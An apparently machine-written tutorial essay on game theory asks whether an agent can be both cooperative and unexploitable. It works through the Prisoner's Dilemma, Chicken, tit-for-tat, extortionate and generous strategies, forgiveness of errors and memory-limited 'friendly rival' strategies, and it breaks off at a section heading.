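# Can an agent be both cooperative and unexploitable?

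## Two goals and why they conflict in a single encounter

In game theory, an agent is cooperative if it reaches mutually beneficial outcomes with willing partners, and unexploitable if no partner can profit at its expense. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Either property is easy to have alone. An agent that helps everyone will cooperate with every willing partner, but any cheat can exploit it. It could avoid this by helping nobody, but then it would miss every joint gain.

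Economists, evolutionary biologists and computer scientists have all asked, often using different terms, whether one strategy can be both cooperative and unexploitable. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, require "security" against antagonistic partners and "efficiency" with partners inclined to cooperate. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, trained agents to bargain and concluded that part of the tension between the two goals is fundamental. Whether an agent can achieve both depends largely on what it can learn about its partner before it acts, and the conflict is starkest in a single meeting where it can learn nothing.

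### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two traders agree to swap parcels by post. Each can send the goods (cooperate) or an empty box (defect), and neither learns what the other did until both parcels are on their way. Each would most like to receive goods without sending any, but both prefer a real swap to an exchange of empty boxes. Game theorists call this structure a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the table below, the agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

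| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection, and S = 0 for cooperating against a defector. The dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, which holds here (6 > 5). Without that condition, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily.

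An agent that defects gets 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so defecting is its best reply whatever the partner does. As Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, the agent can work this out without knowing anything about its partner. But if both agents defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could switch to defecting and get 5.

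The Prisoner's Dilemma is still in regular use. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, includes it among four social dilemmas. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* is sceptical of such tests because the game is very simple, models' training data probably includes it, and their behaviour changes with the wording. These are fair objections to using the game to predict behaviour, but they matter much less when the aim is to work out what a strategy can and cannot guarantee, for which simplicity helps.

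One more quantity is necessary for that. A player's security value is the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the other does. To find it, take each available strategy, including randomised ones, work out the payoff against the worst possible partner, and pick the strategy whose worst case is best:

security value = max over own strategies of (min over partner's strategies of own expected payoff)

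In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst case is 0 for a cooperator and 1 for a defector. Randomising between cooperating and defecting gives a worst case between 0 and 1, so the security value is P = 1.

### What counts as cooperative

In this game, an agent is cooperative if it and its partner both earn close to 3 whenever the partner is a copy of the agent or a different agent that would cooperate if the agent does.

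Of the two goals, performing well against copies of oneself is easier to check. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a strategy efficient if two players using it in a repeated game keep cooperating fully even when each occasionally makes a mistake. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly require that a learning algorithm playing against itself earn nearly as much as it would in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players.

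But copies of an agent share all its conventions, and strangers may not. Stastny and colleagues therefore compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their algorithms cooperated either way. In games with several reasonable ways to split the gains, agents that had trained separately did worse, and much worse when they followed different ideas of fairness. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which language-model agents had to find mutual gains with unfamiliar partners. The organisers modelled the partners' behaviour on human types such as naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators.

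### Four senses of "unexploitable"

There is less agreement about the other goal. At least four definitions are in use, and a strategy can meet one while failing another.

The mildest form of unexploitability requires only that the agent be *secure*, meaning that it earns at least its security value or falls short by no more than a stated small amount. Powers and Shoham call this safety. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a secure agent averages at least about 1 against any partner, however much that partner earns.

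A strategy is *never outscored* if its long-run average is at least as high as the partner's, whatever the partner does. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund call such strategies competitive in *Partners or rivals?* (2015); Murase and Baek call them defensible strategies or rivals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, a strategy that is never outscored is also secure. The two players' payoffs in any round add up to 6, 5 or 2, so a player that gets at least half the total averages at least 1.

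The reverse does not hold. Suppose that, over a long series of rounds, an agent cooperates as long as its partner has cooperated in at least two thirds of the rounds so far, and defects for good once the partner falls below that. No partner can hold the agent's long-run average below 1. Yet a partner that repeats the pattern cooperate, cooperate, defect keeps the agent cooperating forever. The agent then averages 2 and the partner about 3.67, which is more than the partner would have averaged by always cooperating.

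*Never the sole cooperator* is a condition that must hold in every encounter, not just on average. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied programs that read each other's source code before a single game in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. One of their examples, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will.

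In repeated games, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Against a partner that always defects, it cooperates alone in the first round and loses 0 to 5, then draws every later round 1 to 1. After 100 rounds it has averaged 0.99 to the partner's 1.04, and the gap keeps shrinking, so tit-for-tat is never outscored in the long run. Whether the first-round loss matters depends on how much later rounds count. Hilbe and colleagues note that if later rounds count for less than earlier ones, a strategy that is never outscored can never be the first to cooperate.

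The fourth sense concerns the partner's incentives. An agent *does not reward bullying* if a partner that insists on an unfair share earns no more than it would from the fair outcome. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, illustrate the problem with the game of Chicken, in which each player either yields or dares:

| | Partner yields | Partner dares |
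|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Agent dares | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Yielding guarantees the agent a payoff of 0.25, which is its security value. If the players took turns daring, each would average 0.625. But if the partner commits to daring every time, the agent's best reply is to yield, which secures its 0.25 and gives the partner 1. A partner that expects this reply has good reason to bully the agent in this way.

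In Chicken, refusing means giving up security. To keep a partner that always dares from averaging more than 0.625, the agent can yield in at most 62.5% of rounds. Its own average is then at most 0.156, below the 0.25 it could get by always yielding. An agent that never yields is never outscored, but it gets nothing against this partner. So in some games no strategy meets all four senses, and the senses can't be placed on a single scale of caution.

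Existing algorithms run into this conflict. Powers and Shoham's algorithm is provably safe and does well against itself, but they report that it always yields to a bully in games like Chicken. More recently, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained an agent that quickly worked out the best response to whatever partner it met, then froze it and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to force the first into cooperating on unfair terms.

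In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an agent that always defects is unexploitable in all four senses. It earns at least 1, never earns less than its partner, never cooperates alone, and never lets a partner earn more than 1. But it also earns only 1 against a copy of itself, a third of what each would earn if both cooperated.

### An agent that knows nothing about its partner

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with no information about its partner cannot tell cheats from partners willing to cooperate, so it cannot treat them differently. However elaborate its reasoning, its probability *p* of cooperating is the same for every partner.

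A partner that defects gives it S when it cooperates and P when it does not, so its expected payoff is

*p*S + (1 − *p*)P = P − *p*(P − S) = 1 − *p*

This is also its guaranteed payoff, since a cooperating partner would give it more. Against a copy, which draws its own move independently with the same *p*, it expects

3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

The middle term covers the cases where exactly one of the two cooperates, when the agent is equally likely to get 5 or 0. A defecting partner earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*.

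| *p* | Guaranteed payoff | Payoff with a copy | A defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.29 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the guaranteed payoff steadily falls and the payoff with copies steadily rises, so every gain in cooperation reduces security. Only *p* = 1 gives copies the full 3, because every outcome except mutual cooperation gives the pair a total of less than 6. Near *p* = 0, each point of guaranteed payoff that the agent gives up adds about three points to its payoff with copies, but near *p* = 1 it adds only one. Even with the better rate near *p* = 0, an agent willing to fall 0.1 short of its security value can earn only 1.29 with copies.

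Changing the definition of "unexploitable" helps somewhat. A defector outscores the agent by 5*p* on average, and the agent is the sole cooperator with probability *p*, so two of the stricter senses rule out any cooperation. The requirement not to reward bullies is more lenient here, because a defector earns more than the fair payoff of 3 only when *p* exceeds one half. The agent may therefore cooperate half the time. Copies of the agent then earn an average of 2.25 against each other, which is better than 1 but well short of 3.

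An old argument holds that two copies of an agent should cooperate anyway. Conitzer and Oesterheld present it for AI systems, which may well meet copies of themselves. Whether the agent cooperates or defects, its copy will probably do the same. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what one should expect given that one does it, so it favours cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes, so it favours defecting. Philosophers have not settled the matter, but the calculation above does not depend on it. The argument gives an agent a reason to cooperate when it knows it is facing a copy, and an agent that knows this already has information about its partner. If it cooperates without knowing, a defector still gets 5 and the agent gets 0.

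People seem to be in much the same position. According to Hilbe and colleagues, experiments suggest that many players would like to cooperate if the other player does too. In a single game without binding commitments, they cannot make their cooperation conditional, so they have to either trust the other player or defect.

### What information can change

Suppose instead that the agent receives some evidence about its partner before it moves. It can then follow a conditional strategy, in which its action depends on that evidence. Instead of a single *p*, it now has two probabilities of cooperating, one with willing partners and one with defectors. Its payoff with copies depends only on the first, and the payoff it can guarantee itself depends only on the second. With perfect evidence, the agent can set the first to 1 and the second to 0, which earns it 3 with copies and still guarantees it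 1. So in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the conflict comes entirely from not knowing who the partner is.

Even imperfect evidence helps. If the agent misjudges one partner in ten, independently each time, it cooperates with 90% of its copies and 10% of defectors. It then earns an average of 2.89 with copies and 0.9 against defectors. Without evidence, an agent that earns 0.9 against defectors earns only 1.29 with copies.

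This example assumes a fixed error rate, but the rate may change with real partners. A defector gains by passing for a willing partner. A willing partner is also waiting for evidence about the agent, so each may wait for the other to commit first. The evidence may be the partner's past moves, records kept by third parties, the partner's code, or a partial signal of what it will do, and each kind addresses deception and mutual waiting differently. The classic remedy is repetition, since folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium.

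Better information does not help the agent facing a bully in Chicken. The agent already knows exactly what its partner will do, and it must still choose between taking 0.25 and making both of them worse off. Stastny and colleagues found the same difficulty in agents that accept more than one standard of fairness. Such agents reach agreement more often, but a partner that accepts only its own favourite standard gets its way every time. In this case, both sides want to cooperate but disagree about the terms. For any source of information, we therefore need to find out how close it brings an agent to earning 3 with willing partners while guaranteeing itself 1 against the rest, and whether the remaining shortfall comes from poor evidence or from a dispute that no evidence would settle.

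## Repeated play when every move is seen

Suppose the two traders swap parcels every week, and each finds out afterwards what the other sent. An agent still has to choose its first move blindly, but after that it can respond to what its partner has done.

Let δ, the discount factor, be the probability that another round follows the present one. A player that is certain of further rounds but cares less about later ones fits the same mathematics, with δ as the weight on the next round. To make payoffs comparable with those of a single game, multiply the discounted total by 1 − δ:

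normalised payoff = (1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

Here u₁ is the payoff in the first round, u₂ the payoff in the second, and so on. A player that gets 3 in every round has a normalised payoff of 3, whatever δ is.

### How retaliation sustains cooperation

A strategy called grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects forever. A partner that always cooperates with it earns R = 3. A partner that defects gets T = 5 in that round and at most P = 1 in every later round. Counting from the round of the defection, the partner does at least as well by cooperating if

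R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

If the chance of another round, δ, is at least 1/2, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium and each earns 3 per round. The threat to defect forever is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone. No harsher threat is possible, since any player can secure 1 per round by defecting, so no strategy can sustain steady mutual cooperation when δ is below 1/2.

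This is one case of the folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a general version. If some pattern of moves gives each player more on average than its security value, and the players are patient enough, then some equilibrium of the repeated game gives them exactly those average payoffs. As in the proof above, both players follow the pattern, and if one departs from it, the other holds that player down to its security value from then on. In some games, punishing forever would hurt the punisher too, so the threat might not be credible. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this with punishments that last only a set number of rounds.

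Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, needs more patience than grim trigger because it forgives. A partner can defect once, accept a payoff of 0 in the next round while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. It gains 2 now and loses 3 one round later, so the retaliation deters it only if 3δ ≥ 2:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3

Against grim trigger, the same defection lowers the partner's payoff by 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.6, that loss makes cooperation the best reply to grim trigger. But a partner facing tit-for-tat can get 3.125 by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which leaves tit-for-tat with 1.875.

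### The price of cooperating first

Against a partner that always defects, grim trigger and tit-for-tat both cooperate once, get S = 0, and then get P = 1 in every later round. Their normalised payoff is

(1 − δ)S + δP = P − (1 − δ)(P − S)

With these payoffs, the expression equals δ, and no partner can push either strategy below that. Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, and tit-for-tat cooperates again only after the partner has cooperated while tit-for-tat defected, a round that earns tit-for-tat 5.

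| δ | Expected number of rounds | Guaranteed payoff | Payoff with a copy | A permanent defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 3 | 1.04 |

In a single encounter, an agent guaranteed at least 0.9 could earn only 1.29 with copies of itself. When play lasts ten rounds on average, it can keep the same guarantee and earn the full 3 with copies of itself.

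The rest of the shortfall is unavoidable for any strategy that opens with cooperation. Against a permanent defector, such a strategy gets 0 in the first round and at most 1 in each later round, so it falls short of its security value by at least (1 − δ)(P − S). This minimum loss approaches zero as the player becomes more patient, but it is positive whenever δ is below 1.

Waiting before offering cooperation is a poor way to reduce this loss. If δ = 0.9 and an agent defects for ten rounds before playing grim trigger, its guarantee rises from 0.9 to about 0.965, but its payoff with copies of itself falls from 3 to about 1.70. An agent that never cooperates first is perfectly secure, but two such agents defect forever.

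### When both players know which round is last

Suppose both players know the game will last exactly 100 rounds. Both defect in round 100, because no later round can reward cooperation or punish defection. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Fudenberg and Maskin note that, with a fixed last round, defecting throughout is the only equilibrium outcome.

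People do not play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they behave much the same in long games of known length as in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. The argument assumes that each player is certain that the other is rational, and certain that the other is certain of this. It also requires them to keep expecting defection after a long run of mutual cooperation, which their assumptions rule out.

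A small doubt about a partner's strategy can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a player believes that its partner will probably defect in all 100 rounds but may be playing grim trigger. If the partner always defects, cooperating in the first round scores 1 point less than defecting from the start. If the partner is playing grim trigger, cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 302 points, whereas defecting from the start earns 104. Cooperating in the first round therefore gives a higher expected score if the chance of grim trigger is above 1 in 199. Fudenberg and Maskin prove the more general result that, in a long enough game, an arbitrarily small chance that a player is "irrational" in the right way can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

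The political scientist Robert Axelrod avoided the problem in his second computer tournament, around 1980, by not telling entrants how long matches would last. Tit-for-tat won, as it had won his first. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and reran the contest 25,000 times with the payoffs used here. Tit-for-tat averaged 2.878 points per round and won about 63% of the reruns. It never defects more often than its opponent, so it didn't outscore its opponent in any match, but it won overall because so many entrants cooperated with it.

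However, the ranking depends heavily on which strategies enter. Knight and colleagues found that the original field especially favoured tit-for-tat. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them. The guarantees calculated above hold against any opponent, but they do not show which strategy will score highest against a particular field.

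### Extortion, generosity and refusal

Retaliation can also serve a player that wants more than its share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can use strategies that force a linear relation between the two long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They call these strategies zero-determinant, after a determinant that equals zero in their proof. The results assume the game continues indefinitely without discounting.

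The table shows one of their examples. The player looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the probability in the second column.

| Previous round | Chance of cooperating next | Change in cooperation | (Own payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the player cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
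| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get the third column, count cooperation in the previous round as 1 and defection as 0, and subtract that from the chance of cooperating next. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, use this quantity for a proof without determinants. Over a long game, a player switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, so the changes average zero. In every row, the last column is 26 times the change, so it must average zero too. Therefore

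player's average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1)

This argument holds for any strategy the partner uses, even one with a longer memory. The partner can gain a point only by giving the player three. Its best reply is to cooperate in every round, which earns it 1.91 and the player 3.73. Press and Dyson call such strategies extortionate, and they call the multiplier, here 3, the extortion factor. With a factor of 1, the same method can produce tit-for-tat, which forces the two averages to be equal.

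With these payoffs, no opponent outscores an extortioner, but an extortioner is not cooperative. When two extortioners meet, each enforces its own equation, and both equations hold only if each player gets a payoff of 1. Murase and Baek (2023) point out in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* that natural selection therefore favours extortioners only in small populations.

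Generous zero-determinant strategies measure both payoffs from 3 instead of 1. For example, a player that cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 after the four outcomes in the table enforces

3 − player's average = 2 × (3 − partner's average)

With this generous strategy, the player bears the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation, and the partner can average 3 only if the player does too. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that generous strategies dominate in all but the smallest evolving populations. But they are not secure. Against a permanent defector, this strategy still cooperates in two ninths of rounds and averages 0.78, while the defector averages 1.89. The loss recurs throughout the game, so patience does not reduce it.

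What happens to an extortioner depends on how its partner responds. With an extortion factor of 3, the long-run averages are:

| Partner's strategy | Extortioner earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| The generous strategy above | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |

If the extortioner switched to a fair strategy that opens with cooperation, it would earn 3 against any of these partners. Extortion earns more than that only against the partner that always cooperates. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a strategy unbending if a greedier extortioner earns less against it. The generous strategy is an example, since raising the extortion factor from 3 to 10 lowers the extortioner's payoff from 2.20 to 2.05. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that PSO Gambler, a strategy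 found by a machine-learning search, is also unbending.

A player who refuses a bully loses less here than in Chicken, where refusing meant falling below the security value. Tit-for-tat gives up the 1.91 on offer but still gets its guaranteed 1. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusal may bring a better offer if the extortioner is watching for resistance, but if it has fixed its strategy and stopped watching, the partner just ends up with less.

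Experiments with people have had mixed results. Chen and Fu cite studies in which people often refused to give in to extortion, and their refusal hurt the extortioners more than it hurt them. In the laboratory games of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played against computer programs. Extortion outscored generosity when the games were long and the players knew that their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Perhaps people saw little point in punishing a computer to change its behavior.

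### Partners and rivals

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak observe that most well-known strategies for this game fall into two classes, partners and rivals. A partner strategy earns R against a copy of itself, and if the other player's defections push its payoff below R, the other player also gets less than R. It therefore cooperates with copies of itself and does not reward bullying. A rival strategy never earns less than the other player.

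Always defecting and extortion are rival strategies, and the generous strategy above is a partner strategy. Murase and Baek note that tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both partner and rival strategies as long as nobody makes a mistake. Even without mistakes, this holds only if the future counts as much as the present. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak explain that when the expected number of rounds is finite, a partner strategy must never defect first and a rival strategy must never cooperate first, so no strategy can be both. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat earns 0.9 against a permanent defector, which earns 1.4.

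Still, without discounting, no opponent's total lead over tit-for-tat can exceed the largest payoff difference possible in one round. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) calls a strategy with this property essentially unbeatable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the largest difference is 5 points. An opponent gains 5 points on tit-for-tat by defecting while tit-for-tat cooperates. To do so again, the opponent must first get tit-for-tat to cooperate, which means cooperating while tit-for-tat defects and losing the 5 points it gained. The same argument works for every symmetric game with two actions.

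In games with more actions, tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable exactly when one can give each action *x* a fixed score f(*x*) such that the payoff difference between the players is always the difference between their actions' scores. Tit-for-tat always plays the opponent's previous action, so the opponent's total lead after *n* rounds is

[f(x₁) − f(y₁)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + … + [f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)] = f(xₙ) − f(y₁)

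where the x's are the opponent's actions and y₁ is tit-for-tat's opening move. Everything else cancels, and what remains is no more than a single round's difference. Rock-paper-scissors has no such scores. There, an opponent can beat tit-for-tat in every round after the first by playing whatever beats its own last move.

A more selective imitator copies the opponent's action only if the opponent earned more in the previous round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rule is the same as grim trigger if it starts by cooperating. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) proves that an opponent can build an unlimited lead over this imitator only if the game contains a cycle like that of rock-paper-scissors. The idea came from an experiment in which people set output levels in a simulated market against various computer algorithms. On average, the participants easily beat every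 algorithm except the imitator.

*Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (Ueda, 2023) extends the result to more than two players. Ueda calls a game unexploitable if any set of actions includes one that never earns less than anyone else's, provided that the others also choose from that set. When players repeat such a game indefinitely, the selective imitator's long-run average is at least as high as every other player's, and the same is true of some zero-determinant strategies. The simplest example is the public goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a common pot.

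These results concern relative payoffs only. In Chicken, an imitator whose partner always dares will soon dare every time too. Both then get 0, which is below their security value.

### Many equilibria, fair and unfair

Patient players can sustain outcomes other than fair cooperation. Always defecting is a best reply to always defecting at any δ, so two agents can stay at 1 each forever. One agent can also always cooperate while the other repeats the pattern cooperate, cooperate, defect, which gives them averages of 2 and 3.67. If either deviates, both defect from then on, so even the disadvantaged player prefers to comply and keep its 2. The folk theorem allows outcomes almost as lopsided as 1 and 4.33.

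The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria the players will reach. Suppose one agent expects equal shares, the other expects the lopsided pattern, and each will punish any departure by defecting forever. In the third round, the second agent defects, as its pattern requires. The first treats this as a departure and starts defecting, which the second also treats as a departure. From then on they earn 1 each, although both were willing to cooperate and both saw every move.

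## Forgiving mistakes without inviting abuse

So far, players have always made the moves they meant to make. Suppose one of the two traders means to send goods but sends an empty box by mistake. This is an execution error, in which a player makes a move they didn't intend and both players see the result. If a thief instead empties the parcel on the doorstep, the sender has cooperated but the receiver sees a defection. This is an observation error, and the sender may not know that anything went wrong.

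Both kinds of error bring back part of the conflict that repetition had removed. An agent has to forgive accidental defections to keep cooperating with willing partners and punish deliberate ones to protect itself, but it can't tell which kind it faces from an empty box alone. Most of the theory deals with execution errors, which are easier to handle because the players at least agree on what happened.

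### One error between two tit-for-tat players

Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat, and in round 2 Alice defects by mistake:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | C | D (error) | C | D | C |
| Bob | C | C | D | C | D |

Bob copies Alice's defection, Alice copies Bob's, and they go on retaliating in turn. Each averages 2.5 while this lasts. The next error is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection, and from mutual defection a further error leads back to alternation. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting:

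¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Two players who chose their moves by coin toss would do equally well. Making errors rarer does not help in the long run, because it lengthens the bad phases as much as the good ones.

### Forgiving at random

One remedy is to ignore isolated defections. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner defects twice in a row. But a partner that defects every other round never triggers retaliation, and averages 4 points per round while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5.

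Generous tit-for-tat makes its forgiveness unpredictable. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability *q*. As with tit-for-tat, a partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 at once and can lose 3 in the next round, but now it loses the 3 only with probability 1 − *q*. When later rounds count as much as the present one, the defection does not pay if

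3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, or *q* ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3

A partner who always defected would earn 1 + 4*q*, which exceeds 3 only when *q* is above 1/2, so 1/3 is the stricter limit on *q*.

With *q* = 1/3 and a 1% chance of error on every move, two generous players average 2.97. But generous tit-for-tat forgives a permanent defector a third of the time, so it averages only 0.67 instead of 1, while the defector earns 2.33. As with the generous zero-determinant strategy, patience does not reduce this loss.

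An agent can make itself more secure by forgiving less. With *q* = 0.1, it is guaranteed at least 0.9 and still averages 2.91 with copies of itself at the same error rate. It needs less forgiveness when errors are rarer. Random forgiveness therefore still involves a trade-off between security and cooperation, but a much milder one than in a single encounter.

### Keeping track of who was at fault

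Random forgiveness treats every defection alike, whereas contrite tit-for-tat tracks each player's standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. The strategy defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. When both players use this strategy and Alice defects by mistake, she cooperates in the next round while Bob defects once in return. Bob's defection was justified, so he keeps his good standing, and both cooperate from then on. A permanent defector never regains good standing and exploits the strategy only once.

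Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. After Alice's mistake, she defects again and Bob switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both return to cooperation. Against a permanent defector, the same rule makes the strategy cooperate every second round, so it averages 0.5. The defector averages 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

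In *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) propose a strategy that cooperates as long as the partner's total defections exceed its own by no more than a tolerance Δ. With Δ = 1, a single error provokes no retaliation. When two such players meet and errors are rare, each defects on average about (2 + 2Δ)/(1 + 2Δ) times per error in its own moves. For Δ = 1 this is 4/3, so retaliation adds only a third to the defections that errors cause directly. Against a permanent defector, the strategy cooperates Δ + 1 times and then stops.

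The table compares these strategies. The last two columns leave out errors and the opening rounds.

| Strategy | With a copy, 1% errors | Against a permanent defector | The defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (*q* = 1/3) | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Cumulative reciprocity (Δ = 1) | 2.99 | 1 | 1 |

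Li and colleagues prove that cumulative reciprocity forces equal long-run payoffs on both players, whatever the partner does and however common execution errors are, so no partner can outscore it in the long run. But its tolerance lowers its payoff when future rounds count for less. At δ = 0.9, it averages 0.81 against a permanent defector, compared with 0.9 for tit-for-tat.

A strategy that recovers from mistakes against a copy of itself also may not recover against a different strategy. Cumulative reciprocity and win-stay lose-shift are both cooperative, but they repair mistakes in incompatible ways. When errors occur, they reach all four outcomes equally often against each other, so each averages a payoff of 2.25.

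People seem to keep something like a running count when deciding whether to cooperate. Li and colleagues had 86 pairs play at least 20 rounds, half of them with a 10% chance that the computer would reverse each decision. The cooperation rate was 73.3% without errors and 62.7% with them. Of eight candidate strategies, only cumulative reciprocity correctly predicted every decision of a substantial number of players in the games with errors. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) introduces a newer, related strategy that counts how often the two players' actions have been consistent and cooperates once that count passes a threshold.

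### How much memory is necessary

Running counts and standing both carry information forward from the whole game. Murase and Baek asked in 2020 whether a strategy that looks only at a fixed number of recent rounds can be efficient and defensible. A strategy is efficient in their sense if the probability of mutual cooperation with a copy of itself approaches 1 as the error rate approaches 0. It is defensible if, in a game without errors, it is never outscored, whatever the opening moves. They call a strategy that meets both criteria a friendly rival because it is both a partner strategy and a rival strategy.

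A deterministic strategy that remembers only one round cannot both prevent exploitation and restore cooperation after a mistake. To prevent exploitation, it must defect after cooperating alone, or a partner who always defects could exploit it in every round. It must also defect after mutual defection, or the same partner could exploit it in every second round. Now suppose Alice and Bob both use such a strategy and are cooperating when Alice defects by mistake. Bob defects next. If Alice goes back to cooperating, they take turns defecting, and if she keeps defecting, they both defect. Either way, mutual cooperation cannot return until someone makes another error.

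With two rounds of memory, there are 16 possible histories and so 2¹⁶ strategies. With three, there are 64 histories and 2⁶⁴ strategies.

| Rounds remembered | Deterministic strategies | Friendly rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.84 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 × 10¹² |

Among the memory-two strategies, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only eight are both. There are 7.0 trillion memory-three strategies that are both, but they make up a smaller share of the total, about one in 2.6 million.

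To test defensibility, Murase and Baek drew a graph of all the histories a partner could bring about and searched it for loops. If some loop makes the strategy's user the sole cooperator more often than the sole defector, a partner can repeat it forever and score higher than the user. They could not check 2⁶⁴ strategies one by one, so they used a supercomputer to fill in the instructions gradually. As soon as a partial strategy contained such a loop, they discarded every strategy that shared those instructions.

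Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, had already found one of the eight memory-two solutions. Their strategy normally plays tit-for-tat. After its own mistake, it plays the opposite of its partner's last move until cooperation returns or the partner defects twice in a row against its cooperation. If Alice defects by mistake against Bob, who uses the same strategy, she plays D, D, C, C while he plays C, D, D, C, and they cooperate from then on. Only Alice's own error starts this repair routine, so a partner cannot trigger it at will. Alice can therefore announce her strategy without risk that Bob will exploit it.

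### CAPRI's five rules

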